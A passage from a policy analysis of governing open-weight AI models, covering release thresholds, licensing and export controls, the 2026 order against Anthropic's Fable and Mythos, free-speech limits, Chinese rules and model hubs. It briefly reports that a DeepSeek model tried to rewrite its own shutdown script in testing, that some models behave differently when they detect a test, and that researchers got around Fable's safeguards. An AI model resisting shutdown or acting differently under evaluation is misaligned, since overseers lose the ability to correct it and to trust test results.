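This sorting takes place while the developer still controls the model, unlike a duty to monitor or withdraw it. The framework also places few demands on small developers. Models well below the closed frontier need only light evaluation, while a model that exceeds it needs intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring.

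But the framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be, and it leaves developers to judge the four factors together without a test for any of them, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions. The last factor is especially awkward because, under the framework, the same model can be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a vulnerable one, but a download is available in both at once. The framework is also voluntary, and Z.ai, which helped write it, earns its income from the kind of model it covers.

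A release that is only slightly more capable than the models people can already download appears to add little risk. The next developer can then make the same argument using that release as the baseline. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can accumulate and recommend periodic reviews. California's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter about comparisons with other models. It excludes information that is already public in a similar form only if the source is something other than a foundation model, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer there can't excuse its model's dangerous answers by showing that a rival's model gives them too.

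### How certain a developer would have to be

The main objection to relying on checks before release is that the developer has to get one irreversible decision right. Suppose tests miss a dangerous ability with probability p, and misuse then causes the same amount of harm every week. If a closed provider notices and fixes the problem in four weeks, the expected harm is 4p weeks' worth. If a published copy remains useful to attackers for two years, the expected harm is 104p weeks' worth. To keep the expected harm equal, the open-weight developer's tests would have to miss such abilities 26 times less often. For example, if the closed provider's tests fail 5 percent of the time, the open-weight developer's could fail only about 0.2 percent of the time.

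Real harm would not be so regular, but the calculation shows how large the demand is. Nobody has observed 500 comparable releases to learn how often tests fail. Ordinary tests show only the minimum a model can do. Tampering tests come closer to showing the maximum, but they can't cover methods invented later, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The EU Code and the November framework both call for retesting after release, which can reveal a developer's mistake but doesn't let the developer undo it.

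Taken literally, this objection goes too far, because no amount of testing gives certainty and so no capable model could ever be published. If equally capable weights are already public, withholding another model prevents little harm and deprives researchers and businesses of its benefits. The objection is much more persuasive against the first open release of a dangerous ability. In that case, a developer can offer the model through an API while outsiders test modified versions under controlled conditions, then decide from the results whether to publish the weights.

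## Licensing and export controls on AI models

Under a licensing rule, a developer needs a government's permission to release a model, and the government can refuse. Refusing before the developer publishes the weights keeps them private, but even a day after publication, people may already have copies.

### How a licence requirement works

A licensing law has to define what it controls, who must apply, which act needs permission and what happens after a refusal. A release licence requires a developer to get approval before it offers a model to anyone, at home or abroad, while an export licence requires approval only for passing the model to foreigners.

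In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most export licensing through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The exporter applies for the license. The regulations also treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

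An American company that wants to send a controlled model's unpublished weights to a partner in Brazil must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, stating what it is sending, to whom and for what purpose. BIS can approve the transfer, attach conditions or refuse. The company can contest a refusal, but it can't send the weights in the meantime. Wilfully exporting without a licence is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

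This procedure assumes a known recipient. A company that uploads weights to Hugging Face can't say who will receive them, because anyone in any country can download them.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to hold a licence. The Verge Today's *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end* describes the central requirement, registration with an independent oversight agency. To keep the licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. Because the licence covered development, an open-weight developer would have needed one too.

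Congress did not adopt the framework. In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would have required federal testing of advanced models before they reached the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

The 2026 bills differ most in whether the government could stop a release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to the most advanced models at least 21 days before launch. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the developer would not need approval or have to fix any problems the agency found. An American open-weight developer could comply as easily as a closed one, but the agency could not stop it from publishing a dangerous model.

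The FRONTIER Act also relies mainly on disclosure. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and would add independent audits and an emergency power. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, lists a transparency report before or at deployment, incident reports, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A daily penalty suits a missing report better than an unlawful publication, which the company can't undo.

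Other proposals would let the government intervene directly. Under a bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). For published weights, such an order has the same weakness as the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047. A Senate draft reported in September comes closer to a release licence. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

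Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, banning superintelligent AI outright and pausing advanced development until a new federal regulator had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Sanders's office, the ban includes any system that people could "easily" modify to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That wording is particularly relevant to open weights because anyone can modify them, so a developer could not defend a release by showing that the model was harmless as published.

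### The rule that controlled only closed weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and created an export control specifically for model weights, listed as 4E091. The control required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It did not apply to published weights.

The Bureau's stated reason was that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives the more practical reason that nobody can control how weights spread after publication. If open models became dangerous enough, a government could decide that the risks outweighed the benefits and require a licence before publication, but it still could not control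 the spread of models already released.

Under the exclusion, a company could need a licence to share a large model's weights privately with a foreign university, but not to publish the same weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls. However, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the rule would have covered few open models even without the exclusion.

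The control never took effect in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it, saying the rule "stifled American innovation". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign data centres. In the meantime, BIS had no list-based control on model weights that it was willing to enforce. When the government wanted to restrict a model in June 2026, it sent a letter to a single company.

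### The order against Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. By June it was offering two successors built on the same technology, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable had extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for testing such models. The order explicitly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", including one for publishing models.

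Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, and within hours it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The trigger was a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts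 and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. BIS can send one confidentially, with immediate effect and without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. It had previously used such notices to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

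According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This was a strange basis for an order covering every foreigner, including Canadians and Germans, and the letter did not identify the military-intelligence uses at issue. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits an advanced AI model better, but it doesn't settle whether a user in Germany receives an export by asking the model a question.

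### Is using a hosted model an export?

When a German user queries Anthropic's model, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of controlled technology, but a control limited to them would have affected only foreign employees who work with them directly, not ordinary customers.

The Harvard essay argues that access alone is not an export under the existing rules. BIS said in 2016 that merely having the chance to see technology does not "release" it, because a release must reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has revealed.

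The possibility of distillation (training another model on a model's answers) doesn't seem to make answering users' questions a release under the deemed-export rule. Commerce could argue that it does, because users can copy some of a model's abilities this way, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the rule already excludes a comparable case. Sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is not a release, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

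Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer explaining how to build a controlled cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, which Anthropic would plainly have released to the user. This theory could justify restrictions on dangerous answers. To justify blocking every foreigner from asking the models anything, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, the point the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

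Critics of the order can point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, and it would be largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The order shows that the government can get a closed model withdrawn in an evening, but it is weak evidence that the law allows this.

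### How access returned, and what followed

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could, without a licence, give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of "trusted partners", including their foreign employees. The letter, which Reddie quotes, let major American firms and government agencies use the model again. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Fable remained restricted.

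The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring customers' access to Fable on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that the models returned with new guardrails and with classifiers that detect attempts to bypass the safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Licensing agencies give this kind of approval, but Congress had not created one, and the June executive order had disclaimed one.

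OpenAI soon received a similar demand. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and explained that the government had asked it not to launch more widely. It received permission for a broad launch in early July. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for testing new models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, since companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre often criticises the administration, but OpenAI's own statement supports the central claim, since the company held back a planned broad launch at officials' request.

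Several senators wrote to the administration in August to ask what standards it applies when it restricts the release, export or use of a model. Their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set the rules itself and explicitly mentions open-weight models. Under its proposal, the president could temporarily restrict a model but would have to disclose the restriction and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

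### The same letter to an open-weight developer

Now suppose that Anthropic had published Fable's weights in May and the same letter had arrived in June.

If Anthropic had released Fable's weights under an open licence, it would have had a strong legal defence. Section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes published technology and software, including anything posted on a public website without limits on further distribution. Openly licensed weights fit this exclusion almost exactly, though a licence that prohibits redistribution could weaken the defence. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the section for the hosted Fable too, but that seems a stretch, because Anthropic had let people use the model but had not published it.

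The exclusion is only a regulation, and Commerce has made exceptions to it before. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication, as do computer files that let a machine produce a gun. Commerce could try to add a similar exception for model weights. According to the Harvard essay, the law behind these regulations lacks the protection for "informational materials" that limits the president's power to impose economic sanctions. So the main legal obstacle to an exception for weights would probably be the Constitution's protection of free speech.

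If the weights had been public, even a valid order would have achieved little, because Anthropic could have shut down only its own service and deleted only its own uploads. As a later compromise, Commerce let Mythos return to a list of approved partners and then let Fable return with better filters. Neither step would have worked, because anyone could have copied the weights and removed the filters. Only people who depended on Anthropic's own service, or on an American host that chose to obey, would reliably have lost access.

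Export controls are also hard to apply to a foreign developer, because it is not exporting anything from the United States. When Moonshot uploads Kimi from Beijing, an American who downloads it is importing a Chinese model. American officials nevertheless suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in 2026, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Import controls would fit that aim better, and a 2019 executive order already lets the government restrict information technology from foreign adversaries. Such restrictions could discourage American companies from using Kimi, but they would not remove the model from computers in Germany or from a criminal's laptop.

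Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". For models not yet trained, these include the chips and cloud services that developers need. For a finished American model, the last chokepoint comes just before its developer uploads it.

### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. If publishing weights counts as speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, meaning the government prevents speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

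The best precedents for open-weight developers come from encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to post encryption software online, because foreigners could download it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code, and a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. AI researchers can similarly argue that they publish weights to share a scientific result, and that other researchers learn by examining them.

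Model weights may have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, which programmers write and other programmers can read. A training algorithm produces the weights, and nobody can read a trillion of them. They are more like object code, which people mainly want for what it does. Being unreadable doesn't settle the question, since the First Amendment protects music, and a music file is also a list of numbers that only a machine can read. But playing the file reveals what the musician wanted to express, while running a model produces answers that its developer has never seen.

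A court could also accept that weights are partly speech and still allow a restriction. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. Such a law must serve a substantial government interest and not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. A licence that depends on whether a model can break into computer networks might pass this test, but one that depends on the model's political opinions almost certainly would not.

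Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whichever way the courts decide. These could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under that ruling, the censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and prove that the film was unprotected. The June letter to Anthropic had no deadline and no automatic court review. A release licence could include both without much difficulty. The burden of proof would be harder to meet, because the evidence that a model is dangerous may be a hacking method that the government doesn't want to describe in public.

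The First Amendment does not protect Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, when it publishes from Beijing, but it does protect Americans who host or download its models. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive publications from abroad since 1965. In January 2025 the Court nevertheless upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mainly because the app collected Americans' data. That reasoning would apply to a chatbot hosted in China, but hardly to a Chinese model running offline in the United States, because it would not send users' data to China.

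### Bans, release licences and safe harbours

A government could ban publishing the weights of models above a certain capability level, require a licence for each release, or offer a safe harbour. A safe harbour protects a developer from some lawsuits or penalties if it has taken specified precautions. For open-weight models, these could include testing a version of the model with its refusals removed, having outsiders check the results, and releasing the model in stages.

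| | Ban on publication | Release licence | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the risk | The legislature, for a whole class of models | An agency, one model at a time | The developer, with a court checking later that it took the precautions |
| What a mistake does | Keeps harmless models closed | Delays a harmless model or approves a dangerous one | Lets a dangerous model out and may leave its victims without compensation |
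| Free-speech objection | Strongest | Strong, but weaker with deadlines and court review | Weak, because developers choose whether to take part |
| Developer with no American business | Can ignore it | Can ignore it | Has little to gain from it |

A ban is the simplest of the three to state and the easiest to apply to a domestic company. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement one. The US government could stop American companies from publishing new models, but their users could switch to Chinese ones. According to an article in Just Security, ending American open-weight development would cause this switch without slowing Chinese progress. Most universities, start-ups and governments can't afford to develop advanced models themselves, so they will build on whatever is free. This argument is much weaker against restricting the first open release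 of a model with a dangerous ability, because users would have no equivalent model to switch to.

Requiring a licence for each foreign user would amount to a ban. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, "destroying the core of open access". Such controls would also do little about misuse by Americans. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* recommends abandoning export controls that don't work and keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. A release licence avoids the identity checks because it covers the decision to publish and applies equally to foreign and domestic users.

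Legislators have already proposed safe harbours for AI developers in general. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have protected developers from some claims over errors made when professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, used their models, provided that the developers published specified documentation. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, would have let private bodies certify models and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Neither bill was designed around open weights, but open-weight developers face claims over uses that they can't see or stop, so they may value legal protection more than closed providers do.

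A safe harbour helps only developers who would otherwise risk losing a lawsuit. Many may not think they need it, because harm is hard to trace to a particular downloaded model and open licences usually disclaim liability. A safe harbour also can't prevent a reckless company from publishing. It would probably work best for ordinary models, with licensing for the few that introduce a serious new danger.

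### What a licence could do before publication

The US government can regulate an American developer, which controls every copy of its model until it publishes the weights. A licensing agency could therefore require the tampering tests that most open-weight developers have not reported, and have its own experts repeat them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests leading companies' models before release and has examined what some can do without their safeguards. But Hoefer observes that the center has no published standard linking test results to particular restrictions.

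Such a standard would have to use one of two tests that Hoefer describes. Under an incremental test, the agency asks whether the model would let an adversary do something that existing models don't. Under a capability test, the agency restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other available models have it too. The incremental test is fairer and would restrict fewer models, but it requires detailed knowledge of what every other model can do. The capability test is easier to run but could cover almost every advanced model, since nearly all have some sensitive ability. In its favor, Hoefer makes the good argument that a government can't take back an ability that has spread.

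The agency could combine the tests when it reviews open weights. Suppose a company applies to publish the weights of a model that finds software flaws better than any model people can download. Government testers remove the model's refusals and confirm the result. The agency lets the company offer the model through an API but refuses permission to publish the weights for six months, so that software makers can first use it to find and fix flaws. After six months, the agency tests again. If a foreign developer has since published an equally capable model, a further refusal would protect few people, and the agency should normally approve the release.

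The delay helps only if defenders use it. Software companies may patch their current products in six months, but hospitals and factories often run old systems for years. The weights must also stay secret during the delay, so the agency would have to check that the company protects them from theft. The company might still publish abroad through a foreign subsidiary unless the law required a licence for transferring unpublished weights, as the 2025 rule did.

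The agency could also misuse its licensing power by favouring a company with political connections, or by demanding changes to the opinions expressed in a model's answers as a condition of approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote days before the June letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, but only with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Large closed developers might also welcome a process that delays free competitors. Public criteria, a fixed deadline and a right to appeal would reduce these dangers, as would a high threshold that exempts most open-weight releases.

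## Who can still be reached: home governments, model hubs, cloud hosts and users

An American licence requirement binds only American developers, but most leading open-weight models come from China. A government that can't stop a release can still regulate the people who handle the file afterwards. Suppose a company in Hangzhou uploads a large model to Hugging Face. A cloud company in Frankfurt copies the weights and sells access to them, and a recruitment agency in Lyon uses that service in a tool that ranks job applicants. A man in Leeds downloads a smaller version to his own computer.

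### What Chinese law requires of the developer

China's government can intervene first. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and are responsible for what their services generate. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

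China's generative AI measures do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't regulate uploading weights. But most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, which they have to file with regulators. Under an official security standard, companies that build a public service on another firm's model are supposed to use one that has been filed, so a developer that wants Chinese business customers has a reason to file.

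Beijing could stop a release without any of these rules. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it certainly has the ability, "whether through legal or other means". Because DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were published, he infers that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

### Will Beijing restrict releases?

The Chinese government has long demanded both development and security, and Webster thinks it has not yet decided how to balance them for open models. Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights when Xi Jinping called for open source at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Webster points out that openness was only the first of four principles in the speech. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss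 of control.

In his account, open releases bring China goodwill abroad and customers for its cloud companies, and they undercut expensive American models. He doubts that fear of dissidents would outweigh these benefits, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor speech, whichever model wrote the message. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change officials' minds. *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes the researcher Mark Witzke, who also expects that China may find models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". The two disagree more about how close Beijing is to acting than about whether it ever would.

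FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a Reuters report from 7 July that the Chinese government was considering export controls on AI models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) took part in closed-door talks, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

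The October proposal was much closer to registration. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives the numerical limits for large models, as explained by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the world's top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter limit.

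Openly published models would face lighter controls. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that a company open-sourcing AI technology would receive an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as it filed, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API or an app would not count as an export, but installing it on servers abroad would. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), Beijing's aim is to oversee this transfer of the underlying technology. The American order against Fable and Mythos, by contrast, treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export.

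The Hangzhou company could therefore need an ordinary licence to install its weights privately for one customer in Frankfurt, but only a filing to publish them to everyone. The withdrawn American Diffusion Rule was also, oddly, stricter about private transfers than about publication.

The draft could make some releases harder to clear. It would ban exports of large models trained on "national key sensitive data" (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). It would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to write malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. It is unclear whether these categories would include a general-purpose model that is excellent at hacking.

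Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, even though the list is not yet final. Registration also covers licensing the technology for use abroad and transferring control of its owner to a foreigner, so a developer can't easily avoid it by selling itself to a company in Singapore. Yuyuan Tantian said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

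Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. That seems right. An automatic licence stops nothing today, but officials learn what companies are about to publish and could later refuse applications without building a new system. Other governments would have little say in which models were refused. Beijing might block a model that threatened Chinese networks or exposed Chinese data and still approve one that infringed European copyrights.

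### DeepSeek's own conditions

On 3 December, DeepSeek published a self-imposed policy that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate with existing models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

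Under its risk management policy, DeepSeek can publish a model weaker than the best open-weight model in a given area (level L1) after ordinary safety checks. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones (L2) needs further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an ethics committee. For a model that equals the leading closed ones (L3), DeepSeek must also document a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines". Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee has at least seven members from teams including product, operations, security and law, with outside experts invited when necessary.

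DeepSeek will test every open-weight candidate without the filters used on its hosted service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters, compared with 12 percent with them. But testing without filters does not show the worst a published model could do unless the testers also remove its trained refusals.

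DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. Its reference points move, because each strong open release by any company raises the level below which DeepSeek can publish under the ordinary procedure. DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full safety analysis for L3 models, though each model card will state the reasons for release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. The Chinese government could make the conditions compulsory, and a developer could obey them because they all apply before a model is uploaded.

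### What a hub has to remove

Hugging Face is the next company to handle the file. It stores what other people upload, so EU law treats it as a hosting service. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it promptly removes or blocks the material once it finds out. It must give people a way to report illegal content, but governments may not make it search everything it stores. The heaviest duties, such as annual assessments of systemic risk, begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hajdari reports in *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn* that Hugging Face has more than 18 million developers worldwide. It is therefore probably below the threshold, though visitors without accounts may also count.

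These rules work well for a model built to produce child abuse images, because a hub that receives a report can see that it should delete the file. They are less useful if the Hangzhou company never published a training-data summary. The developer would be the one in breach, and the AI Act places duties on importers and distributors of high-risk systems but none on websites that distribute general-purpose models. The hub would have to guess whether the missing summary makes the file itself illegal.

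Even a willing hub has limited power to stop a deleted model from circulating. It can block exact copies of the file by comparing hashes, but the hash changes whenever someone compresses the model, converts it to another format or trains it a little further. Uploaders also switch sites. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model hub Civitai banned models made to depict real people. Two months later 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. People can also use ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, or share files directly through BitTorrent, which is how Meta's first LLaMA model spread in 2023.

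California has a narrower rule for hubs. Under AB 853, from 1 January 2027, a website that lets Californians download the weights or code of a generative AI system may not knowingly offer one that omits the hidden disclosures required by state law. These disclosures record which system made an image, video or sound recording, and when. The law does not require them in text, so the rule does not affect most language models. It also covers only knowing violations, which protects a hub that has not checked. A hub can verify that the uploaded version of a system adds the disclosures, but not that users will leave them switched on.

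The California AI Transparency Act, which AB 853 amended, tries to deal with such users through the licence. A large provider that learns a licensee has disabled the disclosures must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This is workable for a commercial contract with a known customer, but the Apache 2.0 licence grants its copyright permissions irrevocably and to everyone.

### Making hubs responsible for more

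*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, proposes giving hubs their own obligations because they are "the chokepoint the file actually passes through", but doesn't specify what those obligations should be. An obvious one would be to check, before listing a large model from a commercial developer, that it comes with a training-data summary and, where the law requires one, names an EU representative. Another would be to take down a model when the AI Office finds that it presents an unacceptable systemic risk.

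The documentation check looks worthwhile. It would take a hub little work if it covered only well-known developers, and they would have a strong reason to comply, since a listing on Hugging Face brings them most of their audience. Extending it to all of the hub's three million models would be unreasonable, because many belong to hobbyists whom the AI Act does not cover.

A takedown duty would achieve less. CEPS argues against simply banning dangerous models because files spread through mirrors and torrents in several jurisdictions, but the same problem weakens its own proposal once the first copies are out. Removal would still make the model harder for ordinary businesses to find, and might matter most in the first hours after an upload. To act that early, the hub would need to hold large new models briefly for checks before making them public.

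### One owner for the main hub

In September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Hajdari reports that neither company has said when the deal will close. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware.

A regulator would have more leverage over Nvidia than over an independent Hugging Face, because Nvidia has far more assets and sales to lose. Nvidia might also be able to tell the regulator more. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* quotes the analyst Naveen Chhabra, who expects Nvidia to learn which models and datasets are gaining popularity weeks before the news reports it. A safety agency could also use Hugging Face's download figures to notice that a dangerous modified model was spreading.

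But the US government holds most of the leverage. Nvidia needs export licences to sell its advanced chips to China, so officials in Washington could informally press it to remove Chinese models, for instance, without passing a law that a court could review. European companies that rely on those models would have no say. However, Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the catalogue large and perhaps to be slow in removing popular models. Jed Ellerbroek, an investor quoted by Axios, argues that cheaper models leave more money for chips. If a competition authority reviews the deal, it could make Huang's promise a binding condition and ask how the hub will handle government requests for removal.

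### Which models need a rented machine

A downloaded model is of little use to someone who can't run it. The weights have to fit in a computer's memory, and the amount needed is roughly

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter or fewer, and users often compress the weights to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. A mixture-of-experts model generally needs memory for all its parameters, not only the active ones. The table shows the memory needed for the weights at 4 bits, and long conversations need more.

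| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | What can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | About 18 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | About 59 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip, or a desktop with a lot of memory |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | About 336 GB | Five such chips, or more slowly a workstation with 512 GB of memory |
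| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | About 1,400 GB | Eighteen such chips, usually rented |

Rules for cloud companies therefore barely affect people running models of up to roughly 120 billion parameters. For models of several hundred billion, they reach people who want the model to run fast or can't afford a workstation. Above a trillion parameters, they reach nearly everyone except large organisations that own data centres. The man in Leeds can run the Qwen model in his bedroom without asking anyone, but he would probably have to rent machines to run Kimi.

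Webster notes that the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to operate at full capacity, which means serving many people at once. One person needs much less. At an assumed rent of 3 dollars per chip per hour, three servers with eight chips each would cost 72 dollars an hour. A criminal gang could afford that for an afternoon, so whether the cloud company knows who is renting matters more than the price.

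### What cloud companies can check

The company in Frankfurt runs the model itself, so a government could require it to look for abuse or order it to stop offering a particular model. Its customers could then move to another host, though.

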